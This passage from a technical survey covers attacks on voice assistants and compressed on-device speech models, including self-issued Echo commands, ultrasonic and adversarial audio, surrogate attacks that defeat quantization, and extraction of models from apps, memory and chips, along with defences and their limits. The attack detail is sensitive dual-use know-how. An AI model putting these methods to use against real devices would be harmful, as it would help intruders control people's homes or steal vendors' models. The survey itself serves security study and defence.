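The attack worked best when the device was among other objects, probably because they reflect sound back to the microphones. More than half of the 18 Echo owners in a survey kept their device in such a place. The researchers used the volume fault and their own accounts to turn off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, make calls in 11 of 15 and buy items in all five.

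The commands are audible, so the attack depends on the owner being out, asleep or in a distant room. In three households, everyone in the same room heard them, but nobody beyond an adjacent room could make them out.

The team reported the problems to Amazon in January 2021. According to Esposito's doctoral thesis, *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (2023), Amazon fixed two of them between December 2021 and January 2022. It blocked the remote route through radio apps in the form the team had demonstrated, and it fixed a flaw that let a malicious app run silently for over an hour while posing as Alexa. Esposito calls the fixes partial and does not list the route through a paired phone or the volume fault among them. Amazon rated the severity as medium, whereas the US standards institute NIST rated the self-issued commands 9.8 out of 10.

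### A genuine wake word by an unexpected route

In these attacks, the signal that reaches the detector contains a recognisable "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", so even a perfectly accurate detector would accept it. The error is assuming that a person nearby said it. False wake words, and the music that stopped an Echo from detecting its wake word, instead exploit errors in the detector.

These attacks would therefore get past a retrained detector or a second check in the cloud, as a plain recording of the wake word would. A better recogniser might even help the attacker, because it would handle the distortion from ultrasound better.

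These attacks give little support to the claim that on-device models are easier to attack. The weakness is in the microphone or in how a speaker handles its own sound, and it remains wherever the speech recognition runs. Amazon's servers, for example, interpreted the commands that the Echo gave itself. An attacker benefits from buying the same model of phone to study its microphone, but would benefit just as much if all the phone's speech recognition ran in the cloud.

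Esposito and colleagues also tested adversarial audio on the Echo. They used its own loudspeaker to play songs in which another team's software had hidden commands. In the best case, 16% of the samples woke the device and 2% completed a command, while ordinary synthetic speech woke it almost every time. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also found Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby more resistant to adversarial audio than earlier research had suggested. Attacks designed with full knowledge of one model did not work well on these commercial systems. To wake a device, an attacker may find it more practical to play a plain recording by an unusual route.

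### Blocking ultrasound with ultrasound

Liu and colleagues also used adversarial audio to defend the phone. Their defence is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single sound that makes a recogniser misunderstand almost any speech to which it is added. The phone's own loudspeaker plays it continuously at 18 kHz. If d is this sound and d′ is what remains of it after the microphone has converted it, the team looked for a d such that

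error( f(x + d′), f(x) ) > 0.7 for nearly every forged command x, with |d| < ε

Here f is a speech recogniser, the error is the share of characters that change, and ε limits the volume. The team found d by following the recogniser's gradient, as an attacker would. Because an attack's start time and carrier cannot be predicted, they varied both at random during training.

The perturbation disrupts forged speech but not real speech because of the same squared term that makes the attack possible. The microphone multiplies the attacker's carrier by the perturbation, which produces a difference frequency in the range of speech. Normal speech has no such carrier, so almost all of the perturbation stays near 18 kHz and the phone filters it out.

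The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts to wake the phone with SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack when the attacker was 50 cm away, and the assistant still responded to normal voice commands. Most other defences either only detect an attack, by which time the command may already have run, or switch off the microphone, which disables the assistant for its owner too.

The defense's 98% success rate is less reassuring against a transmitter that can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts. The team also does not report testing the defense against an attacker who knows the perturbation and designs a command to withstand it.

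By the two-tone formula, the defence should also weaken at high carrier frequencies. A 30 kHz carrier differs from the 18 kHz perturbation by 12 kHz, which is above the 8 kHz limit of audio sampled 16,000 times a second. Yet Liu and colleagues report that the defence improved slightly as the carrier frequency rose. They attribute this to dispersion, which doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Children can also hear 18 kHz, which is why Zhang and colleagues avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz. Playing a sound all day would also use battery power, but Liu and colleagues don't measure how much.

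### Filtering the microphone

A filter can stop ultrasonic commands only if it acts before the microphone or amplifier converts them, because by the time the signal is digital, the forged speech occupies the same frequencies as real speech. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend microphones that don't respond to ultrasound, and cite the iPhone 6 Plus as having one that resists it well. Such microphones would address the cause, but only in new devices.

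They also propose a circuit that detects the ultrasound before the filter, extracts the speech it carries and subtracts that speech from the recording. Real speech would be unaffected because it has no matching ultrasound, but this defense also needs new hardware.

Software can look for traces of the conversion instead. Zhang and colleagues found that normal and forged speech differ between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and trained a simple classifier to detect the difference. It classified all 14 test clips correctly, but only seven of these were attacks, so its true detection rate could be as low as 65% at the 95% confidence level. All the voices came from two speech synthesis programs. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) explains that another method, EarArray, relies on ultrasound fading faster with distance than audible sound. EarArray compares the signal at several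 microphones, which many smart speakers already have.

None of these methods would stop an Echo from obeying its own loudspeaker, because that sound is audible from the start.

### Checking who or what is speaking

Playback detection, also called liveness detection, tries to tell a person from a loudspeaker. Esposito and colleagues describe one method that looks for low frequencies that loudspeakers produce and human voices don't, and another that detects the speaking person's breath but needs a sensor the Echo Dot lacks. Playback detection could stop self-issued commands and perhaps ultrasonic ones. However, a detector trained on ordinary loudspeakers may not recognise ultrasonic commands as playback, because the speech signal forms inside the microphone.

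The main drawback of rejecting artificial speech is that it would lock out some disabled people, who use synthetic voices to control their devices. Esposito found that existing defences have this problem because they reject all artificial speech as malicious. He proposes letting users choose how much artificial speech to accept. At one level, the device would reject only commands that it had played itself.

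Speaker verification, which Siri uses on personal devices, turns a voice into a list of numbers and accepts the voice if the list is similar enough to one made from the owner's recordings. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, then tried 89 others on an old iPhone. Thirty-five of them woke it. SUAD's high success rate suggests that imitating the owner's voice gets past newer checks too. As Wang, Yan and colleagues point out, cloning a voice requires no knowledge of the verification model, so keeping the model and the stored voice profile secret doesn't prevent it. Alexa can learn users' voices, but Esposito and colleagues say that Amazon does not use voice recognition to block commands, because known attacks can fool such checks.

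An Echo can reject its own speech because it has access to the audio it is playing. Esposito and colleagues suggest running the wake-word detector on the outgoing audio too, and ignoring any wake word that the device is about to play. The device could also use its microphones to check whether the sound comes from one direction, as a person's voice would, or from several. In his thesis, Esposito developed a twin neural network, which compares two inputs, to recognise self-issued commands while still accepting other synthetic voices. He reports that it outperformed existing anomaly detection methods. The network would not help if the sound came from a television or another smart speaker in the same room.

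## Spoken-command models compressed for small devices

Moving a speech model from the cloud to a device usually requires shrinking it. If shrinking makes the model easier to fool, the move helps attackers even when they learn nothing new about the model. Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Acoustic Adversarial Attacks in Microphone-equipped Smart Home Devices*, tested this possibility on audio models when most research on adversarial examples used full-sized networks. Later results on images partly conflict with theirs because of differences in how researchers attack networks whose numbers are rounded.

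### Two ways to shrink a network

The team used two compression methods. Low-rank factorization replaces a layer's table of weights W, with m rows and n columns, by a product of smaller tables:

W ≈ U × diag(s) × V

Here U has k columns, V has k rows, and s is a list of k numbers called singular values. The layer then needs about k × (m + n) weights instead of m × n. For example, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, but setting k to 16 reduces that to 16,400. Bhattacharya and colleagues set k to 16 or 64 depending on the type of layer, which reduced the models' accuracy by less than 2%.

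Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Suppose the largest weight in a layer, ignoring its sign, is 1.27. With 8 bits, the stored integers run from −127 to 127, so one step is worth 1.27 / 127, or 0.01. With 4 bits they run from −7 to 7, and one step is worth about 0.181. Four invented weights would become:

| Original weight | 8-bit integer | Value used | 4-bit integer | Value used |
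|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.614 | 61 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.544 |
| −0.203 | −20 | −0.20 | −1 | −0.181 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.270 | −127 | −1.27 | −7 | −1.27 |

Rounding changes an 8-bit weight here by at most 0.005 and a 4-bit weight by up to 0.09. A chip that calculates with integers also rounds the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Rounding the activations matters more for security than rounding the weights, because an attacker who alters the sound changes the activations but not the weights.

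### Attacks on the compressed audio models

The 2020 study used two tasks, recognising the ten command words of the Speech Commands dataset and identifying from three seconds of phone audio which of 19 places, such as a bus or a café, the phone was in. Some of the networks took raw samples as input and others took a mel spectrogram. The smallest network took up 1.8 MB, or about 450 kB at 8 bits, which is still several times the size of a typical microcontroller model.

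The team attacked the models with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. They limited the change to each sample to between 0.1% of full scale (33 out of 32,768), which they describe as virtually inaudible, and 5%. At the upper end, errors made both the full-sized and the low-rank models useless, with some error rates reaching 100%. Compression could do little further harm there because the full-sized models already failed almost completely.

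Bhattacharya and colleagues found that quantizing models to 8 or 4 bits made them more vulnerable, while 16-bit models, the least quantized, behaved much like the originals. They suggest that lower precision reduces the models' capacity. They plot the results for one command model but don't list the values, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

They also tried an attacker without the weights, who designs the sound on one command model and uses it on another. These are the error rates with projected gradient descent:

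| Designed on | Used on raw-audio model | Used on spectrogram model | Used on small spectrogram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-audio model | 100% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| Spectrogram model | 84.6% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Small spectrogram model | 64.6% | 91.0% | 100% |

Such an attacker would hardly need to extract anything. But the three models were trained on the same recordings, and the maker of a commercial detector keeps its training recordings private. The attack could also change each audio sample by up to 10% of full scale, 100 times the limit in the quantization test. Noise at that level might cause some errors by itself.

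### Random noise in the compressed weights

Bhattacharya and colleagues' defence uses the low-rank form. During training, they add random noise to the singular values after every update, so the network learns to tolerate small changes in them. The trained model processes each sound several times, with fresh noise each time, and averages the outputs. The attacker's gradient is then correct for only one version of the model, and the next version may respond differently.

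The training combines this noise with adversarial examples. It rewards the network for classifying ordinary clips correctly, for agreeing across its noisy versions, and for giving similar answers to a clip before and after an attack. The extra memory is small because only the k singular values change between versions. Three versions were enough for good accuracy on ordinary clips, but the device must run the network three times for each decision, which roughly triples the energy.

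This defence worked better against the one-step attack than the three others the team tried. Its advantage shrank when the team used projected gradient descent with larger changes, so part of the protection seems to come from the one-step attack being weak. An attacker can also average the gradient over many noisy versions of the input, as Li and colleagues did over simulated rooms when they composed music to attack the Echo.

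The team then played commands and attack sounds from separate loudspeakers in a real room, with the attack 15 decibels quieter than the speech. They used 128 clips of "stop", "off" and "no". The black-box attack in this test estimates the gradient from the probabilities that the model gives after many small random changes. With the better of two microphones, the raw-audio models made these errors:

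| Command speaker | Attack speaker | One-step attack, normal model | One-step attack, noisy model | Black-box attack, normal model | Black-box attack, noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 25.0% | 26.6% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Far | Far | 79.7% | 72.7% | 60.2% | 39.1% |
| Near | Near | 59.4% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 46.9% |
| Far | Near | 92.2% | 76.6% | 83.6% | 94.5% |

Without any attack, the normal model got 9.2% of nearby commands and 35.2% of distant ones wrong, so distance accounts for some of the errors under attack. Across both microphones and both kinds of input, the defence lowered the error rate in 18 of 32 comparisons, raised it in 13 and left it unchanged in one. It helped more in everyday use. With no attack, it cut the raw-audio model's error rate on distant commands from 61.6% to 30.2% on the cheaper microphone.

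Making the model classify a command as a particular wrong word, such as "stop" as "go", was much harder. These attacks succeeded in at most 34% of clips, and reached that rate only when the speaker playing the attack was near the microphone and the person's command came from further away.

### Why rounding hides the gradient

Rounding to steps of size s is the function

Q(x) = s × round(x / s)

Rounding activations to the nearest multiple of s gives a function that is flat except where it jumps from one multiple to the next. With s at 0.01, activations of 0.6140 and 0.6141 both become 0.61, so the slope between them is zero. At 0.615 the output jumps to 0.62, and the slope there is undefined. Almost every point lies on a flat part, so an attacker who computes the gradient through the rounded activations gets zero. Projected gradient descent uses the sign of the gradient to change each audio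 sample, so a zero gradient leaves the sound unchanged.

Compression may leave the network just as easy to fool and only disable the attacker's usual method of finding a sound that works. Researchers call this gradient masking.

An attacker can get around the staircase function's lack of a useful gradient by treating it as a straight line with a slope of 1. Carlini and Wagner used this method in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) against MP3 compression, which also has no useful gradient. Individual gradient updates were probably wrong, but the errors averaged out over many updates. The resulting sounds still fooled a speech-to-text model after compression, but they needed about 15 decibels more distortion.

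According to *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024), the ramp trick doesn't carry over easily to microcontrollers. The standard software for these chips splits each number's bits between whole and fractional parts differently for a layer's inputs, weights and outputs. Someone who has the weights can convert the network back to full precision, attack that version, then round the result and try it on the device, but this is only a transfer attack.

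### The dispute over 8-bit networks

Costa and Pinto compared 8-bit, 16-bit and full-precision versions of three image networks of the kind used on microcontrollers. The 8-bit versions were generally the hardest to fool, followed by the 16-bit ones. They found that quantization moves images further from the decision boundary, where the network's output changes. It also tends to erase small perturbations, though it can amplify large ones. Adversarial images designed on the full-precision networks transferred poorly to the quantized ones.

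In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) argue that the attacks were simply unsuited to quantized networks. They instead trained an ordinary full-precision network, the surrogate, to imitate an 8-bit network that sorts pictures into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 benchmark), using only the class the 8-bit network chose for each of 50,000 images. The surrogate agreed with the target on about 83% of images. They then ran projected gradient descent on the surrogate, where the gradient is intact, and the resulting images reduced the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

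They set this beside earlier results that they took from Costa and Pinto. The figures are the percentage points of accuracy that each attack removed:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | 8-bit network | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Confidence scores | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square, limit per pixel | Confidence scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Square, limit on total change | Confidence scores | 19.7 | 41.0 |
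| GeoDA | Chosen class only | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Boundary | Chosen class only | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Surrogate, one step | Chosen class only | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Surrogate, projected gradient descent | Chosen class only | 47.3 | 44.6 |

The 8-bit network resisted only the attacks that rely on confidence scores. ZOO, for example, estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores, but quantization makes the scores change in steps, so they often stay the same. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original. It worked equally well on both versions of the network, which supports the argument that much of the apparent robustness was gradient masking.

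Some of the robustness was real, though. The Boundary Attack changed pixels by up to 0.08 of their range on the 8-bit network but only 0.01 on the full-precision one. That fits Costa and Pinto's finding that quantization moves images away from the decision boundary. The equivalent for sound would be an attack that still works but has to be louder.

Huckelberry and colleagues also claim more than the table supports. They call their attack specific to quantized hardware, yet it removed almost as much accuracy from the full-precision network. It lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, more than the best score-based attack (19.7 points) but not more than the Boundary Attack or GeoDA. The rows also use different perturbation limits, so the exact gaps mean little. The attack's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries. The Boundary Attack needs thousands for each image, or millions for a thousand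 images, while the surrogate needs 50,000 once, however many images are attacked. Those 50,000 queries took between half an hour and 3.4 hours on three commercial boards, because the attackers fed the images straight into the chip in place of the camera's signal.

### Whether the image results apply to speech

All of this evidence comes from images, and a limited search found no similar test on a keyword model. The closest speech evidence is the 2020 study, in which 8-bit command models were easier to fool, the opposite of what Costa and Pinto found. The studies used different networks and attacks, so the type of data may not explain the opposite results.

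A second image test suggests that a wake-word detector might resist the surrogate attack better than a ten-class network, since the test, like wake-word detection, has only two possible answers. In this benchmark, called Visual Wake Words, a model decides whether a picture contains a person, and no sound is involved. The surrogate attack removed at most 12.7 points there, and the Boundary Attack and GeoDA removed none. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class network has a simpler boundary, with no similar third class that a slightly altered image could be mistaken for. Each query also gives the attacker less information.

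Getting training data for the surrogate would be another obstacle. For CIFAR-10, Huckelberry and colleagues used the target's own 50,000 training images. An attacker could do the same with a model trained on Speech Commands, but not with Alexa's detector. Playing 50,000 one-second clips through a loudspeaker would take about 14 hours without pauses, which is slow but possible for somebody who owns the device. The image results suggest that a copy can be useful even when it is far from exact, although Chen and colleagues had dismissed copying as too inaccurate.

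### Adversarial training on spoken commands

Adversarial training is the defence with the best measurements on command models. In place of the usual training objective, the engineers choose weights θ that

minimise the average over x of [ maximum over d in S of L( f(x + d), y ) ]

where f is the network with weights θ, and x, y, d, S and L are as in the first section. Before each update they attack the current network, then train it on the altered recordings. That makes training much slower, but the finished network is no larger and no slower than before.

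Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *VIC-KD*, measured how much this helps networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters. They used the twelve-class version of Speech Commands and let each sample move by 0.15% of full scale, or about 49 steps. The attack combined three methods with full knowledge of the model. The last training method in the table is their own, VIC-KD, with WavLM as the teacher:

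| Model | Parameters | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 94.4 million | Ordinary | 98.9% | 6.5% |
| WavLM | 94.4 million | Adversarial | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| XVector | 80,400 | Ordinary | 96.4% | 3.1% |
| XVector | 80,400 | Adversarial | 94.7% | 80.3% |
| XVector | 80,400 | VIC-KD | 96.4% | 86.3% |
| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | Ordinary | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | Adversarial | 93.7% | 79.3% |
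| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | VIC-KD | 95.4% | 83.7% |

Without adversarial training, a larger model was no safer. WavLM is about 1,200 times larger than XVector, yet under attack both were less accurate than random guessing (8.3%). With adversarial training, WavLM answered 95% of commands correctly under attack, and the small models about 80%. This is the clearest sign that fitting a model onto a small device makes it less secure, although WavLM also has a different design and was pretrained on a lot of other speech. A vendor that runs recognition in the cloud can use a model that is both large and robust, but only if it trains the model adversarially.

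VIC-KD recovers part of the difference. A small student network learns from a large teacher, as Amazon's compressed speech recogniser did, but the student hears an attacked version of each clip and the teacher hears the original. The student must match the teacher's internal description of the clip. Two further terms in the training objective keep it from giving every clip the same description and from storing the same information twice. The attacked clips are essential because a student does not inherit robustness from its teacher. An XVector network that learned from an adversarially trained teacher by ordinary imitation scored only 7.2% under attack. Training with VIC-KD took four times as long as with an earlier method of robust imitation.

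A variant that needs less computation adds a penalty to the training objective so that the network's output changes smoothly with its input. López-Espejo and colleagues report that one keyword model trained this way did better on noisy and distant speech than the same model retrained on adversarial clips.

These gains apply to small changes in digital files. The music that silenced the Echo was far louder than 49 steps, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained against faint hiss to withstand it. The benefit should survive compression, since Costa and Pinto found that defences of this kind kept their effect in image networks after quantization.

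### Cleaning the sound first

A defence can also leave the network unchanged and process the sound before the network receives it. An adversarial perturbation often consists of faint detail that MP3 compression discards. *ADAGIO* (2018), a program for testing attacks and defences on a speech-to-text model, showed that MP3 and the AMR speech codec could remove much of the effect, but its attackers had not planned for the compression. Carlini and Wagner's result with MP3 shows that the attack works again when attackers plan for compression, and the only benefit to the listener is that the perturbation is louder. Costa and Pinto report a similar limit in images, where preprocessing was very good at removing small perturbations but failed against larger ones.

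A more elaborate version purifies the recording with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing the noise a little at a time. AudioPure (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds enough random noise to a recording to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. The result should be close to the original speech. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, cite AudioPure when they warn that defences of this type often reduce accuracy on ordinary speech. Purification also requires a lot of computation, because the device must run a second neural network that generates sound, possibly several times, before the detector can start.

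On a microcontroller the options narrow quickly:

| Defence | Added work for each decision | Likely fit on a microcontroller |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, including VIC-KD | None | Good |
| Simple filter | Small | Good, but weak against an attacker who expects it |
| Noise in compressed weights | About three runs of the network | Possible on mains power |
| MP3 or speech codec | Encoding and decoding all audio | Uncertain |
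| Diffusion purification | One or more runs of a generative network | Poor |

In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues call the efficiency of preprocessing on such devices an open question. Their example boards run at 120 to 216 MHz, compared with 3.2 GHz for a Galaxy S24, and preprocessing must share the processor with the detector. A phone could apply a computationally heavy defence only after its always-on detector had triggered, which might stop a false command but not a missed detection.

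### Attackers who know the defence, and real rooms

Pizarro and colleagues tested a defence that needs no training. A speech recogniser can run with 32-bit numbers or either of two 16-bit formats, and a perturbation tuned to one format often fails in another. Their method picks a format at random for each recording. On one model, the word error rate on ordinary speech stayed at 2.04%, while the share of runs that produced the attacker's exact sentence fell from 100% to 61%. In the other runs, the model may still have transcribed the speaker incorrectly.

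Running all three formats and comparing the transcripts can also reveal an attack, and takes 0.08 seconds per recording on a large graphics processor. But when the team designed perturbations to work in all three formats at once, every attack succeeded and the detector did no better than chance. Combining it with another detector forced the attacker to use far more noise, in one case slightly louder than the speech, but these attacks also succeeded.

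Switching number formats at random would not suit most small chips, because many of their accelerators run only quantized networks. Pizarro and colleagues describe an image defence that switches between integer sizes, but they say it reduces accuracy even on ordinary input.

The other recent change in testing is to account for room acoustics. Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, simulated more than 8 million over-the-air attacks on two large speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec. Accounting for room acoustics raised the recognisers' word error rates by up to 94.5% in relative terms. Tests that ignore acoustics can therefore understate what a well-prepared attacker could do.

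Cullen and colleagues also propose two measures of loudness instead of one, because the attack sounds different near its loudspeaker, where somebody might notice it, than at the target microphone. The 2020 room test shows the limits of a single measure. Bhattacharya and colleagues kept the attack 15 decibels below the speech throughout, yet the normal raw-audio model's error rate under the one-step attack ranged from 25% to 92% depending on where the two loudspeakers stood.

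## Copying a model from a device its owner controls

An attacker who wants to design adversarial audio on the real detector first needs its weights. If the model runs in a data centre, the attacker can only send it inputs and observe its outputs. If it runs on a phone or speaker, whoever holds the device may also be able to copy the model from storage or read it from memory while it runs. This is a strong argument that on-device processing makes model extraction easier, but nearly all the measurements come from models that process images.

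### Models stored without encryption

Sun, Sun and Lu (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, scanned 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 602 of these, or 41%, the models were unencrypted, so copying one took little more than downloading and unpacking the app. Only 26% of the machine-learning apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores.

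The scanning program looked for the names of machine-learning libraries in each app, then for files that were likely to be models. To tell whether a file was encrypted, it measured the file's entropy, which describes how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

H = − sum over all values v of p(v) × log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of bytes with the value v. Encrypted data looks random, so every value appears about equally often and H approaches its maximum of 8. Most ordinary model files scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the program used 7.99 as its threshold for encryption.

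The counts are approximate. In a test on 438 apps, half of which used machine learning, the program missed 30 of the 219 that did, or 14%. (The paper gives 6.8% because it divides by all 438.) An entropy test also can't recognise a model that developers have disguised without encrypting it, so some of the 602 apps may have had a weaker kind of protection. The paper reports that 77% of individual models were unprotected, but its counts, 4,254 of 6,522, give 65%.

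A newer sample suggests that unencrypted models are still common. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, collected 403 Google Play apps that use TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for models on phones and smaller devices. These apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models and only 21 encrypted ones, but the team searched for files with the usual names, so it may have missed encrypted models under other names.

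### Reading a model from memory

Encrypting a model file protects it only until the app needs the model. Ordinary machine-learning software can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them into memory first, and a phone's owner can take control of the phone and inspect that memory. (Trusted execution environments, the subject of the next section, would deny the owner this view.)

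Sun and colleagues wrote a second program to test this weakness. It copied large blocks of an app's memory just before the app discarded them, when any model in them was complete and decrypted. It recognised models by typical layer names or by a size matching the encrypted file. If that failed, the team copied memory at other moments, such as when the app loaded or decrypted the model. Of the 15 extracted models the paper lists, 12 came from blocks that apps were about to discard.

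Some developers had added further protection. A loan app encrypted each of its models, bundled them into a single file and encrypted that file again. Another app decrypted and ran its model inside code that was itself encrypted. A malware detector left its model unencrypted but encrypted the input data, on the assumption that nobody could use the model without knowing what input to give it. The team got past all three protections because the phone had to undo them before it could compute an answer.

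The team tried to extract models from 82 apps. It got 29 of them to load a model and extracted the model from 18, which is 62% of the 29 and 22% of the 82. The paper's abstract puts the share at 66% of the apps that protected their models, but even 66% of the 29 would require 19 extractions. The other 53 apps never loaded their models during the tests, which can happen when an app requires registration with a local phone number or bank account. The team also limited itself to two hours per app and gave priority to apps that looked easy, so these percentages don't show what share of protected apps a patient attacker could extract models from.

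Huang and colleagues later tried the same method on their 21 encrypted models and recovered 7. The method sometimes failed to detect the developer's own decryption function and captured nothing useful. In other cases the recovered model lacked the description of its inputs and outputs that an attacker needs to run it. When the team also recorded the data that the app exchanged with the model, they recovered 19. Encryption evidently makes extraction harder, but it rarely seems to prevent it on a phone that the attacker owns.

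### Few speech models, and one Echo

Sun and colleagues counted 88 apps with on-device speech recognition, or 6% of those that used machine learning. Far more, 872, had software to check that a live person was in front of the camera. None of the 15 extracted models the paper lists handled speech, although it lists only one model per app. At the time, developers mostly processed speech in the cloud. Of 1,341 apps that used remote models, 1,075 used them for language tasks such as recognising or synthesising speech.

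This survey doesn't cover the wake-word detectors in Siri and Alexa, because they are part of the device's own software rather than a downloadable app. Outsiders have reached commercial detectors in at least one documented case, on the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues took over. They didn't use the model files to find their accidental triggers, so the study doesn't show what an attacker could have gained from the weights.

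People who steal models from apps often want to use them without paying. Sun and colleagues report that one supplier of face-recognition software charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of phones. They also found 60 cases in which apps from different companies shared a licence, including one that involved 12 companies. A stolen detector for "Alexa" would be worth much less to a rival, because the rival's customers say a different wake word. An attacker is more likely to copy the detector to find sounds that fool it.

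### Reading the chip itself

A microcontroller has connections that engineers use for debugging. If the manufacturer leaves them open, an attacker can copy the whole memory, including the model. Huckelberry and colleagues cite research that copied the memory of three Amazon products and of devices from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus, either this way or directly from the storage chip. They don't say whether that memory held a wake-word model. Many microcontrollers have settings that block reading the memory through these connections, so an open one is often an oversight.

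A side-channel attack can recover a model's weights even when the memory is locked. A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. The attacker records them while the chip processes many known inputs, then predicts how the recordings should vary for each possible value of one weight. The value whose prediction fits best is probably correct. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so there are few to compare.

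Huckelberry and colleagues describe an attack of this type that used electromagnetic emissions to recover the layers, neurons, activation functions and weights of neural networks on two common microcontrollers. Another attack used power consumption to recover weights. *SoK* describes similar attacks on phones that mostly revealed a network's structure, such as its layer types.

These attacks need laboratory equipment and often thousands of recordings, but they are hard to prevent on a small chip. One defence, masking, mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the recordings no longer match the real values. In the worst case Huckelberry and colleagues cite, masking took more than seven times as many processor cycles and eleven times as much memory. They also mention a keyword model that needs 216 of a board's 320 kilobytes of working memory, which leaves no room for that much overhead.

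### Training a copy from the answers

An attacker can also train a surrogate model on the device's outputs for many sounds. This doesn't recover the original weights, but it works on a cloud model too.

Huckelberry and colleagues hypothesize that very small models are easier to copy because the attacker has fewer possibilities to consider. Google's library for microcontrollers supports about 130 operations, compared with more than 1,400 in the full version, and developers often start from the same few public designs. But they note that querying a small device is harder because the attacker must physically have it. In an experiment they cite, copies of two small models, one for images and one for gestures, reached 90% and 69% accuracy.

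Collecting the answers takes time. The surrogate attack on image networks in the previous section used 50,000 queries. Suppose that each trial on a smart speaker takes five seconds, which allows time for the sound, the light and the return to idle:

50,000 × 5 seconds = 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours

If the attacker can feed one-second clips straight into the chip in place of the microphone signal, no pauses are needed and the same number of clips takes about 14 hours. However, the same recording doesn't always wake the same speaker, so a single trial per sound is unreliable. Playing each sound ten times, as Chen and colleagues did in their search for false wake words, would take 29 days instead of 69 hours. In 69 hours, the attacker could test only 5,000 different sounds this way.

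The kind of answer matters too. A light that comes on or stays off tells the attacker much less than a score. If a share p of the sounds wakes the device, each answer carries on average at most

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is the entropy formula again, now with two possible values instead of 256. For different kinds of answer, the limits are:

| What the attacker sees | Most bits per query | Most bits from 50,000 queries |
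|---|---|---|
| Wakes or not, and 1% of sounds wake it | 0.08 | 4,000 |
| Wakes or not, and half of the sounds wake it | 1 | 50,000 |
| One of twelve words | 3.6 | 179,000 |
| A score with 256 possible values | 8 | 400,000 |

For comparison, the 52.5 kB keyword model in the MLPerf Tiny suite contains about 420,000 bits. An attacker needs far fewer to make a useful copy, because many different sets of weights behave almost identically and the attacker can start from a network that already processes speech well. But if the attacker plays random sounds that hardly ever wake the device, most of the 50,000 answers would provide almost no information.

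The attacker can do better by choosing sounds close to the threshold. One way is to blend a sound that wakes the device with one that doesn't, test the halfway point, and keep halving the interval in which the device's response changes. Ten reliable responses locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two sounds.

Huckelberry and colleagues recommend that small devices output only what the application needs and leave out confidence scores where possible, because a score reveals much more than a decision. They also suggest encrypting the output if it goes to another processor. A smart speaker can hide its score this way but not its decision, since the user has to see or hear that it has woken.

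### What the real weights add

An attacker who has the model on a computer can test sounds much faster. If a laptop ran 1,000 one-second clips through the detector every second (an invented figure), it would finish the 50,000 queries in 50 seconds instead of 69 hours. The attacker would see the exact score for each clip, and the vendor would have no record of even the successful ones. The attacker could also feasibly test every candidate sound in hundreds of simulated rooms before playing it aloud.

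With the weights, an attacker can also calculate gradients for the real detector rather than an imitation. *SoK* describes two tools, REOM and TIM, that rebuild models from phone apps in a form that allows this, although rounding in an 8-bit detector would still hinder the calculation.

A third advantage is that an attack designed on one copy should work on every device that runs the same model. In apps, a single model can be widely shared. The 18 models that Sun and colleagues extracted were in 347 apps, or 40% of the 866 apps with protected models (the paper says 43%). One of them, a model for checking that a face is live, was in 81 apps. Wake-word detectors probably vary more, as the Echo's 32 possible versions suggest. An attacker would need the version that the victim uses, and an update could make the attack obsolete.

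These advantages are plausible, but Sun and colleagues measured how easily they could extract models and did not test attacks designed with them. An attacker may also not need the real weights. Li and colleagues built a surrogate from Amazon's published designs and used it to compose music that, when played, reduced the Echo to answering only 10 of 100 calls. Under those conditions, the real weights could have reduced that number only slightly. They might have allowed the music to be quieter or work from farther away, which would matter more in practice, but finding out would require a direct comparison on the same speaker.

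*SoK* (July 2026) concludes that many attacks on phone models depend on strong assumptions about how people use the apps, and that an attacker who has a model cannot necessarily exploit the system around it. One such assumption is that the attacker controls the model's input. Users normally decide what they photograph or type, so even an attacker with a perfect adversarial image may have no way to get it into the victim's app.

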